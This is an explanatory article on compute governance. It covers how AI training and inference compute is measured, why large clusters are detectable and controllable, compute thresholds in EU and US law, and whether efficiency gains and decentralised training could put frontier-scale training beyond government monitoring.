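# Hardware Efficiency and the Feasibility of Unmonitored AI Compute

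## What compute monitoring relies on

Compute governance is the use of computing power, or "compute", as a means of controlling artificial intelligence. Governments practise it when they restrict exports of advanced chips or attach legal duties to models created with more than a certain amount of computation. Many other proposals, including treaties with inspections, depend on the assumption that an advanced model needs a large data centre, and that an outside body can find it and learn what happens inside. More efficient hardware could weaken that assumption. If the same work needs fewer chips, or a smaller building with a modest power supply, more of it might take place on unmonitored compute, meaning hardware whose location or use is unknown to the body responsible for overseeing it.

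### Training and running a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The computer passes a piece of data through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text or images. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples, and apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference.

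Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or part of one). Two of the six compute the output and four compute the adjustments to the parameters. Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Austria's telecoms regulator arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German article on the European rules.

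Inference needs only two FLOP per parameter for each token, so generating one token with this model takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP. That is a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but it is needed again for every token generated for every user. Sastry, Heim and colleagues noted in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most AI compute already went to inference. Amazon's cloud business said inference made up 90 per cent of its own workload.

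### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Its computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). An "H100-equivalent" is that much computing power, whatever chip supplies it. Manufacturers commonly mount eight H100s in one server, which draws 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster is a set of chips that works as a single system, and in AI its servers are usually close together in one data centre. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 H100s, which needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

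Chips rarely sustain their top speed in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, a plausible figure for a well-run system, an eight-chip server would take about a century to perform 10^25 FLOP, while the 20,000-chip cluster would take about two weeks.

Arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to what a machine can do with a large model, because the weights also have to fit in memory. At 16 bits each, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3 405B occupy 810 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, 80 per chip, so in practice the model takes two servers. Storing the weights at lower precision reduces the memory needed. Training needs several times more memory than inference, because the chips must also hold the adjustments to the weights and many intermediate results.

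Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, is often the tighter limit in inference. To produce a token, the chips must read every weight in the model. Sixteen H100s, each reading about 3.35 terabytes per second, need about 15 milliseconds to do this, but only a twentieth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. Operators compensate by processing many requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. In-memory computing, which does the arithmetic inside or beside the memory, addresses the same problem in hardware.

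Performance also depends on the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, servers and sites. Chips that share one model constantly pass intermediate results to each other. In training, they must also combine their proposed adjustments to the model before each new step, so with slow links they spend much of their time waiting. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) stresses that fast interconnects matter as well as raw speed, and observes that training has traditionally taken place in huge single clusters, which has been convenient for governance. With conventional training methods, ten thousand chips scattered over a thousand offices are far less effective than ten thousand in one hall, even though their total FLOP per second is the same.

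### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a better target for regulation than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which people can copy easily.

Large AI clusters can be detected because of their physical bulk. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips consumes as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households. Its building can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and the owner must obtain permits and a grid connection. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. According to the paper, satellite imagery may miss some sites, and locating a data centre does not show which models its owner trains or runs there.

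Other signals fill part of that gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty monitoring and enforcement mechanisms by technical readiness and finds that the most usable ones draw on existing records. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, know from their billing how many chips a customer used, for how long and with what networking. In tests where nobody tried to mislead it, software could distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy using power, network and memory activity. Facility-level power readings are less precise. They cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy scientific computing, and Ansari found no published figure for how often they would raise a false alarm. Cloud records also do not cover machines that a company owns and runs itself. The better evidence therefore depends on a cooperative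 intermediary, and without one an overseer must rely mostly on observing the building and its power supply.

Excludability means that somebody can withhold the resource, which is possible with a chip but not with a published algorithm. Whoever holds a chip decides who uses it, and while it runs one person's job, nobody else can use that capacity.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up each chip's operations per second, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of its links to other chips. They can also estimate a site's computing capacity from its power and cooling.

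Figures collected by Sastry and colleagues show that a few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 per cent of contract production at the most advanced grades in 2020, and it relied on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuits. New entrants need many years and billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues warned that this concentration could change, and Ansari thinks the period in which it makes hardware controls practical is already narrowing.

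These properties depend on different things, so a gain in efficiency need not weaken them all. Detectability depends on large buildings. Supply-chain concentration depends on scarce chips, wherever buyers keep them. Excludability also depends on the chips, but a government can use it only through a party it can reach, such as a manufacturer, an exporter or a cloud company. Quantifiability depends on both buildings and chips, since an official may count chips from sales records or infer capacity from a facility. A technique that shrank the building would therefore weaken detection but leave export controls working. A capable chip from outside the concentrated supply chain would weaken export controls but leave detection working, if training a model still took a hall full of them. American export controls already have a weakness of this kind, because they focus on data-centre chips and largely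 spare consumer devices such as gaming hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that consumer chips keep getting more powerful.

### Thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or cluster capacity above which legal duties apply. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, version of 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds that amount is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission may also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact, even if it falls below the threshold. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change the threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose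 models, as Legal 500 explains in *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The statute, which the document archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Developers of these models must publish transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

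New York adopted the same 10^26 figure in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The article put only a handful of models above that threshold in mid-2026 and cited a projection of more than 200 by 2030. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also uses 10^26. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* reported in late November 2026 that the bill's sponsors were still rewriting it. A recent executive order on frontier models gives no compute figure and leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

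The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Developers had to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Under a separate rule, owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) and links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The drafters evidently expected dangerous training to happen in one very large, tightly connected cluster.

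All the thresholds now in force apply to training compute, and they depend on developers to report honestly. Ansari found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. Physical monitoring matters most for developers who do not report their compute.

More efficient chips alone do not make these numbers obsolete, because a run of 10^25 FLOP is the same amount of computation on any hardware. They change what the run costs and how much of it an outsider could notice. The numbers lose meaning because better algorithms reach a given level of ability with fewer FLOP, and because a developer can make up for modest training by using more compute when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of governance at the inference stage, argues that models below 10^25 FLOP can show frontier-level ability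 if the operator has them reason at length, samples many answers or builds them into larger automated systems. A regulator who monitored only training would miss these gains in ability.

### Three kinds of efficiency

People who say that chips are becoming more efficient may be referring to any of three measures, each of which affects a different part of monitoring.

Work per watt affects whether anyone can detect a site. If chips did ten times as much work per watt, the 20,000-chip cluster's workload would need about 2.5 megawatts instead of 25 and would produce a tenth of the waste heat. A site drawing that much power would use about as much as a couple of thousand homes and would be far less noticeable on a regional grid.

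As work per dollar rises, more buyers can afford the hardware. Sastry and colleagues report that the performance a buyer gets for a given price had been doubling every two to two and a half years, while the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months. Developers covered the difference by spending more to buy more chips. Lower prices do not reduce the size or heat output of a cluster of the same design.

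The more work each chip does, the fewer controlled chips a project needs. If one new chip replaces ten old ones, a smuggler or an unregistered buyer has to obtain only a tenth as many. Work per chip is therefore the measure that matters to export officials and to people who want even small clusters registered.

A gain in one measure of efficiency doesn't necessarily improve the others. A manufacturer can join two pieces of silicon in one package and sell them as one chip, which doubles the work per chip but leaves the work per watt unchanged. An operator can run chips below full speed to save energy on each operation, but will then need more chips to finish on time. A glut of second-hand chips improves only work per dollar. None of these measures captures well the effect of a mediocre chip that an uncontrolled factory can make in quantity. Such a chip might be worse than Nvidia's best per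 watt, per dollar and per chip, and still allow a project to use no controlled chips.

### Four cases of unmonitored use

Whether efficiency gains threaten oversight depends on what somebody wants to do with the unmonitored hardware. A laptop that runs a small chatbot is unmonitored compute too, and no serious proposal tries to watch it. Sastry and colleagues themselves recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any regime. Unmonitored use becomes substantial in four cases, which differ enormously in scale:

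- Training a frontier model, one that matches the best of its day. The American state laws put the entry point at 10^26 FLOP. With 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent of top speed, a run of that size takes about a month. The hardware alone would draw well over 100 megawatts if it consisted of actual H100s.
- Training an older-generation model, for example one at the European line of 10^25 FLOP. A thousand H100s with fast links could do it in about ten months on roughly 1.3 megawatts, before cooling. Such a model trails the frontier, but it may still have abilities that worried regulators when it was new.
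- Running one copy of a capable model. Sastry and colleagues put the requirement at "perhaps only a few dozen chips", and the two servers that hold Llama 3 405B draw about 20 kilowatts.
- Running very many copies, to serve a large public or to put thousands of automated workers on a task. A thousand separate copies on two servers each would take 16,000 chips and some 20 megawatts, although shared processing of requests can cut that considerably.

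In the last case, a large building is needed again, at least when one organisation owns the hardware. It isn't needed when many people each run a copy of an open-weight model on their own machines. Sastry and colleagues note that such use can add up to a great deal of compute with no central owner, though they doubt that any single actor could control most of it.

Proponents of compute governance acknowledge that a single running copy of a model is a hard case for their approach. They describe individual deployments as extremely difficult to detect, and they add that the harm a model causes need not be proportional to the hardware it runs on. One copy that designed a dangerous pathogen would be enough, since the design could then spread like any other file. They therefore propose regulating development, which uses large amounts of compute, before the weights can leak or be released. This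 approach works only as long as training stays visible.

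## The view that efficiency gains will outrun monitoring

Even people who favour compute governance disagree about how long training will stay visible. Some expect compute governance to work for a decade or two and then fail, because better algorithms and cheaper chips will let ever smaller buyers reach a given level of ability. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast published on 22 June 2023, contains an early version of this argument. The guest, Lennart Heim, then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and later co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The host, Rob Wiblin, accepted that controls on large server farms would work for the next few years but doubted that they would work for much longer, because on the trends of the time people would be able to train really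 dangerous models on home computers in about ten years.

### From a supercomputer to a home budget

GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had reportedly cost about $100 million. Wiblin asked when an individual could train an equivalent model for $100,000, a thousandth of the price. Heim combined two trends. Better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given result every year, and the compute a dollar buys was doubling every two years. Together, these trends halve the cost one and a half times a year, so a thousandfold reduction, which takes about ten halvings, would take a little under seven years. Heim estimated seven to eight years, which would be 2030 or 2031.

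For an inspector, cheaper chips increase the number of buyers who can afford a cluster, while better algorithms reduce the size of the cluster needed. If the compute needed to train an equally good model halved every year, it would fall 128-fold in seven years. The single eight-chip server that needs a century for a run at the European threshold could then train an equally good model in about nine months, even with no improvement in chips.

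Heim thought it would probably take longer. The annual halving came from research on image recognition, and nobody knew whether it applied to language models. New ideas might become harder to find, and the leading laboratories had stopped publishing theirs. Memory also grew more slowly than arithmetic speed, so a buyer would still need many chips just to hold a large model.

Wiblin replied that exponential trends soon overcome such obstacles. If training is four times harder than expected, two more halvings make up for it, which takes another year or two. He also pointed out that a great many organisations have $1 million or $10 million to spend and could use fewer chips for longer. He settled on an estimate of perhaps ten years, and 15 at most. After that, he said, governments would have to deny people hardware much more forcefully, gather it in places they could watch constantly, or accept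 that everyone can have such models.

His reply deals with one-off obstacles better than with a slowdown in the trends. If algorithmic progress halved the compute required every two years instead of every year, the thousandfold reduction would take ten years. If algorithms stopped improving, cheaper hardware alone would take twenty. The length of the window therefore depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which chip inspectors cannot observe.

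### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training also helps whoever is already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) include this point in a simple formal model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer invests *i* dollars in compute. Hardware price performance, *f_h*, determines how many operations the money buys, *b* = *f_h*(*i*). Algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, determines how much performance those operations produce, *p* = *f_a*(*b*), provided the developer has enough data. Together, these give *p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)), which they call compute investment efficiency. Both functions rise over time, so a given investment buys more performance each year.

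"Performance" here means a direct measurement, such as a model's error rate on test data. "Capability" means what the model can do in the world. A capability may appear abruptly even while the error rate falls smoothly.

Efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget, large or small, buys more performance.

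Suppose a model with some worrying ability costs $10 million to train. A company with $1 billion can afford it, but a group with $1 million can't. The table shows what each budget can buy as efficiency improves, with the timing based on Heim's 2023 rates.

| Efficiency gain | Years needed | $1 million buys what once cost | $1 billion buys what once cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $1 million | $1 billion |
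| Tenfold | 2.2 | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Thousandfold | 6.6 | $1 billion | $1 trillion |

After the tenfold gain, the small group can train the worrying model. The company can train a model that would have cost $10 billion before the gain, and it still has a thousand times as much compute as the group. The gap is likely to widen, because large investors had been doubling their spending on training compute every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report. If the company kept up that rate for 6.6 years, its budget would reach about $10 billion, and it would have ten thousand times as much compute as the group.

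Heim's later work retains both effects. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the model, warns that many groups with fewer resources will usually soon be able to reproduce a new capability, but adds that the leaders may advance faster than those groups can catch up. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, listed among Heim's publications on GovAI's *Lennart Heim* page, starts from the premise that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. In 2026, Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* turned to him to explain a compute shortage, after heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models found they were exhausting a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. The large companies evidently had no compute to spare, despite years of falling cost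 per operation.

The value of a thousandfold advantage in compute depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has added almost nothing since. Where performance has a ceiling like this, the leaders stop improving and everybody else catches up. Diminishing returns have a similar, weaker effect. But in a direct contest, a slight advantage can win everything, as when one trading algorithm reacts marginally faster than another. Heim's example was the self-driving car. One that is 98 per cent reliable is too unreliable to use, and the first company to get close to 100 per cent may win the market.

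### Fixed dangers and relative dangers

Whether the access effect defeats monitoring depends on what makes a model dangerous. Some dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains just as dangerous after better models are built. For dangers of this kind, the access effect means that oversight of large clusters delays the day when many people can train such a model, but contributes little afterwards.

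Other dangers depend on having more capable models than one's rivals. A state that wants to break into a rival's networks needs better tools than the rival's defenders have, and last year's model may be useless to it. As long as the best models need the most compute, an overseer who watches only the largest clusters will see the developers who pose these dangers. Efficiency gains don't change this, because the leading developers use them to build still more capable models.

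Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of large investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest general-purpose models, where an overseer has the best chance of noticing them. They give a partial exception in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the 10^23 FLOP threshold that President Biden's executive order later set for models trained on biological data. If a specialised model of that size turned out to be dangerous, there would never have been a period when compute monitoring could catch it.

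Loss of control, if it is a danger at all, is also a fixed one. A careful company that found a model uncontrollable could decline to deploy it, but falling costs would keep bringing the same model within reach of less careful developers. Holding back would also narrow the company's lead, which would weaken its ability to defend against them.

### Whether a lead gives time for defence

Heim told Wiblin that the leaders can use their lead to protect everyone else. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the critical period. In that time, the developer can test the model and inform the government. The government can then tighten control over other things an attacker needs, for instance by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The developer can also use its stronger model for defence, finding software flaws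 before weaker models can exploit them. Even if performance has hit a ceiling, a company with more chips can run more copies of a model.

The critical period for building defences is shortest against the attackers with the most resources. In the worked example, a company spends $1 billion on a new model. A group with $1 million needs a thousandfold efficiency gain to reproduce it, which takes about six and a half years at the 2023 rates. A hostile state or a reckless firm with $100 million needs only a tenfold gain, which takes about two years.

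The critical period can also end suddenly. The model used by Pilz and colleagues assumes that people only use AI systems they have trained themselves. Later in the paper, they drop this assumption and note that a developer who publishes a model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly. Theft of the weights can do the same. The lead of closed models over published ones had become small by July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on some important benchmarks, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). The same article describes open models as enormously expensive to build, so such releases don't show that training has become cheap. But they do mean that a government relying on the critical period has to control the publication and theft of weights as well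 as compute.

In some fields, extra time helps little. A software company can fix a flaw and distribute the patch within days, but even a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. Defence also needs permissions that societies may refuse. Automated security software would need access to sensitive networks and authority to act without waiting for a human, and protection against AI-driven manipulation might require reading private messages.

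Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that watch the internet and stop attacks faster than any person could follow. He called the prospect terrifying and said he couldn't see an alternative. Heim was more hopeful, partly because he expected few people to want to do serious harm, but he agreed that society was not on track to prepare in time.

Governments could instead use the time to build stronger controls, such as meters inside the chips that count operations. Ansari cites estimates that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. Heim calculated that the price of a GPT-4 would fall a thousandfold in about the same time. Meters would therefore come into wide use at about the time one small server could do the work they were meant to count, unless governments had ordered them well in advance.

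### Mueller's objection

Wiblin and Heim both assume that governments can at present distinguish AI compute from other computing and monitor it. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, disagrees. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) describes what people call AI as a "globally integrated digital ecosystem" of computing devices, networks, data and software. He argues that its applications are so numerous and so hard to tell apart from computing in general that "AI governance" has no distinct meaning. Governing AI would, on this view, require governing data, chip production and distribution, the internet, cloud companies and software together. Mueller doubts that this is feasible when decisions are spread among countless parties and no state has authority over the whole, and he warns of harm to free expression, competition and experimentation.

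The objection is stronger for consumer hardware than for large clusters. In the interview, Heim stressed that he was talking about AI compute and "not talking about all the compute", and that distinction is workable for large clusters. A hall with 100,000 data-centre accelerators is easy to tell from an office full of laptops, even if both are only computers. A gaming card that can also run a language model is harder to classify, and each improvement in consumer chips makes the distinction harder to draw. Efficiency gains therefore make Mueller's description more accurate, though it fits frontier training poorly today.

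Mueller argues that some proposals would centralise power to an extraordinary degree and could backfire on the people who make them. This objection applies wherever the monitoring threshold is set. Heim had mentioned one such idea, a "compute bank" modelled on proposals for nuclear fuel, in which an international agency would run data centres and decide who could use them, though he added that he wasn't saying it was a good idea. If cheaper training leads governments to monitor smaller and smaller machines, as Wiblin expected, Mueller's objection will become stronger just as monitoring becomes less effective.

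Part of the disagreement is about the danger itself. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller traces the fear of an all-powerful artificial general intelligence to three connected fallacies, and someone who doesn't share that fear has little reason to accept such burdens. The Internet Governance Project, which Mueller directs, took the same position in June 2026. When Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, the project replied in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that a global pause was not a viable way to govern AI.

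### Decentralisation as a benefit

Some people hope that training will spread beyond large data centres. They favour decentralised training, in which many parties contribute hardware and no central organisation is in control. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, presents it as a way to challenge an "emerging oligopoly" of companies and to guarantee public access to capable models. Gensyn, in *GPT home*, asks whether people are comfortable with one or two companies controlling all the leading systems, and adds that smaller laboratories can't afford the compute to test their ideas at scale.

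The concern about concentration is serious, and Pilz and colleagues' model supports it. If large investors keep their lead as costs fall, cheaper training alone will not spread power evenly. Licensing and inspection might further entrench the companies already ahead.

Long also argues that a network could eventually assemble more hardware than any company. He concedes that volunteers would not be enough. The largest volunteer project, Folding@home, peaked at about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second in 2020, compared with some 3.5 × 10^20 for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Payment attracts far more hardware. Bitcoin miners used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's chips would use. But this compares only electricity, and Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point arithmetic. It shows that money can bring many machines into one network,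 but leaves open whether such a network could train a model. The largest decentralised runs that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* examined had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models.

The advocates have money at stake. Long's company, Pluralis, builds decentralised training systems, and so does Gensyn. Jake Brukhman, who wrote the Fair Observer article predicting that decentralised AI will outgrow anything a state can provide, was one of the earliest investors in decentralised AI. He is the founder and chief executive of CoinFund, a venture capital firm that specialises in blockchain companies, and his article proposes paying contributors in cryptocurrency. These interests are a reason to discount the forecasts, but they have no bearing on whether concentrated power is a problem.

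Brukhman says a government can sanction or seize a data centre but not a network of millions of laptops and servers, and considers this an advantage. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised AI, including privacy, but they list the same property as a risk because nobody may be able to shut such a system down. They think export controls would remain relevant even then.

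## The view that advanced training will stay in large facilities

People who expect frontier training to stay visible argue that the leading developers use so much compute, and add to it so quickly, that nobody could assemble as much anywhere else. They can accept that chips are becoming more efficient, and even that training over the internet works. A network that no government can shut down matters much less to an overseer if it can't gather enough hardware to train an advanced model.

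Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, quantified this argument in the group's December 2025 analysis of decentralised training. Sevilla thinks a frontier-scale run over the internet is probably feasible, because developers know several ways to reduce the data their machines exchange and haven't yet combined them all. The obstacle is that decentralised groups probably won't amass enough compute this decade. Ege Erdil, another Epoch AI researcher, was more pessimistic about the engineering, and in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* called frontier training across ordinary computers almost impossible. Sevilla's argument is more useful to examine because it still holds if engineers solve the problem of slow links.

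### The size of the gap

At the end of 2025, the world's stock of AI chips came to about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centre held about 300,000, less than 2 per cent, so there were enough chips elsewhere to match it many times over. However, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The other 4.6 million or so would fill the largest site fifteen times, but their owners bought them to use or rent out. A decentralised project has to outbid paying customers or use idle time on the chips, and Sevilla expects it to reach only a fraction of the stock. The total excludes gaming cards, and Kryś and colleagues listed estimating the potential supply from consumer chips as future work.

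The largest active network that Sevilla found was Templar, which the company Covenant AI ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in cryptocurrency. Sevilla estimated its throughput at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than the 3 × 10^20 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could sustain.

The gap was probably wider than that. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the 72-billion-parameter model that Templar produced. An average of 17 contributors at a time each supplied at least eight B200s, a successor to the H100, and each training round processed about 200 million tokens in about 21 minutes. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, this comes to roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, over 4,000 times less than the Atlanta site. Sevilla's figure for the network may be the rated peak of its chips rather than the rate they achieved.

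Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the 5 × 10^26 or so used for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that Covenant-72B used perhaps 160 chips, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slightly above the 65.6 per cent scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023.

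Each contributor needed the equivalent of a full data-centre server rather than a home computer. At least 70 contributors took part at some point, but the organisers had to extend the training schedule because fewer were active than planned.

### How long catching up would take

Sevilla found that the compute used in decentralised training runs has increased 600,000-fold since 2020, from a very small base, and put the growth rate at about 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap between them would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year. A *G*-fold gap would therefore close in *t* years, where 4^*t* = *G*, or *t* = ln *G* / ln 4.

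A gap of exactly 1,000-fold would close in 5.0 years. Sevilla estimates five and a half years, or until mid-2031 counting from December 2025, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Both gaps are defensible, since the largest decentralised runs in the analysis used from 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, between about 800 and 8,000 times less than Grok 4.

The answer is sensitive to the growth rate, and 20-fold looks high, since a 600,000-fold increase over five full years is about 14-fold a year. The table keeps frontier growth at fivefold and varies the other trend.

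| Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Yearly gain on the frontier | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 2,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 4-fold | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 14-fold | 2.8-fold | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 5-fold | None | Never | Never |

The 20-fold trend implied a decentralised run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. The year's best-known projects fell far short. In June, the company Macrocosmos announced a model with 100 billion parameters, which Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, called the largest pretraining run yet over the open internet. It was the largest by parameter count, but according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, it ran on 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres. Their combined arithmetic speed is about that of 15 H100s, or two servers. Pluralis'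 *What is Agora?* lists a systems test from September that trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, which works out to about a hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute.

Templar's successor shows how fragile such efforts can be. After the Covenant team left, the people who took over its part of the Bittensor network planned a trillion-parameter run, as BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April. That summer, the network produced a model with 10 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes how contributors competed for 70 days to improve on one another's versions of it. The 2026 results don't support the fastest trend in the table, though one slow year doesn't end a trend, particularly one based on a handful of projects.

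### Folding@home and Bitcoin

How far decentralised training could grow depends on how much hardware people would contribute. To estimate this, Sevilla examined two networks that had already attracted a great deal of hardware.

Sevilla puts the peak speed of Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates proteins, at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, about twice Long's figure. At that speed, the network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. That is twice the European Union's threshold, similar to the compute behind GPT-4 or Llama 3 405B, and one twenty-fifth of what Grok 4 needed.

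The calculation assumes that every machine runs at full speed throughout, which no training run achieves. At 40 per cent of peak, the total falls to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. Decentralised systems run even further below their peak. A Pluralis dashboard for a 2026 run showed its chips at 20.5 per cent, and at that rate Folding@home would perform only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days.

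The work also differs, because Folding@home could split its simulations into jobs that each volunteer's computer did alone, while machines that train one model must keep exchanging results. Kryś and colleagues, who put the network at about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million ordinary processors, caution against translating its raw FLOP count directly into AI terms. Volunteers joined in such numbers during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, for a cause most people already understood. Language-model training has so far attracted less donated compute. Pluralis attracted more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips to an earlier run of a 7.5-billion-parameter model, but the dashboard for the later run showed the company supplying 92 per cent of the compute, with everyone else's combined share equal to two or three H100s.

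Bitcoin's miners work for money, and their network is far larger. Sevilla estimated its value using the accounts of IREN, a mining company that reported a cost of $30 million for each exahash per second (an exahash is 10^18 guesses at the puzzle that miners compete to solve). The whole network was running at about 943 exahashes per second, which puts its value at roughly $30 billion. The same amount spent on AI hardware would buy a site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

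This comparison of budgets is little evidence that mining machines could be redirected to AI training. Of IREN's $30 million, $18.9 million went to mining chips, which can't train neural networks, and the rest went to buildings and power connections. Somebody would have to raise most of the money again and spend it on AI chips from the same few suppliers that serve the large companies. The miners' reward would also be hard to copy. Bitcoin pays them automatically in a currency they can easily sell, whereas a training network has to earn its contributors' pay by selling access to its models, or persuade investors that it will. A network on this scale would not be especially well hidden either, because much of its hardware would need industrial sites with heavy power supplies, as IREN's does.

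Sevilla concludes from the two precedents that decentralised training runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 and that the current pace could last three to six years. If the ceilings are fixed, though, growth of 20-fold a year would reach the lower ceiling in about 16 months and the upper one in under three years. By then, fivefold annual growth would have taken frontier runs to around 5 × 10^28 FLOP, well over ten times what a Bitcoin-sized budget could buy in 2025. Decentralised training would therefore reach its ceiling before it caught up with the frontier. Cheaper chips would raise the ceiling somewhat, but they would also make frontier runs larger.

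### The frontier in 2026

Developers have kept enlarging their sites since Sevilla wrote. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents to about 760,000 in May 2026, and is projected to reach 3.7 million by the start of 2028.

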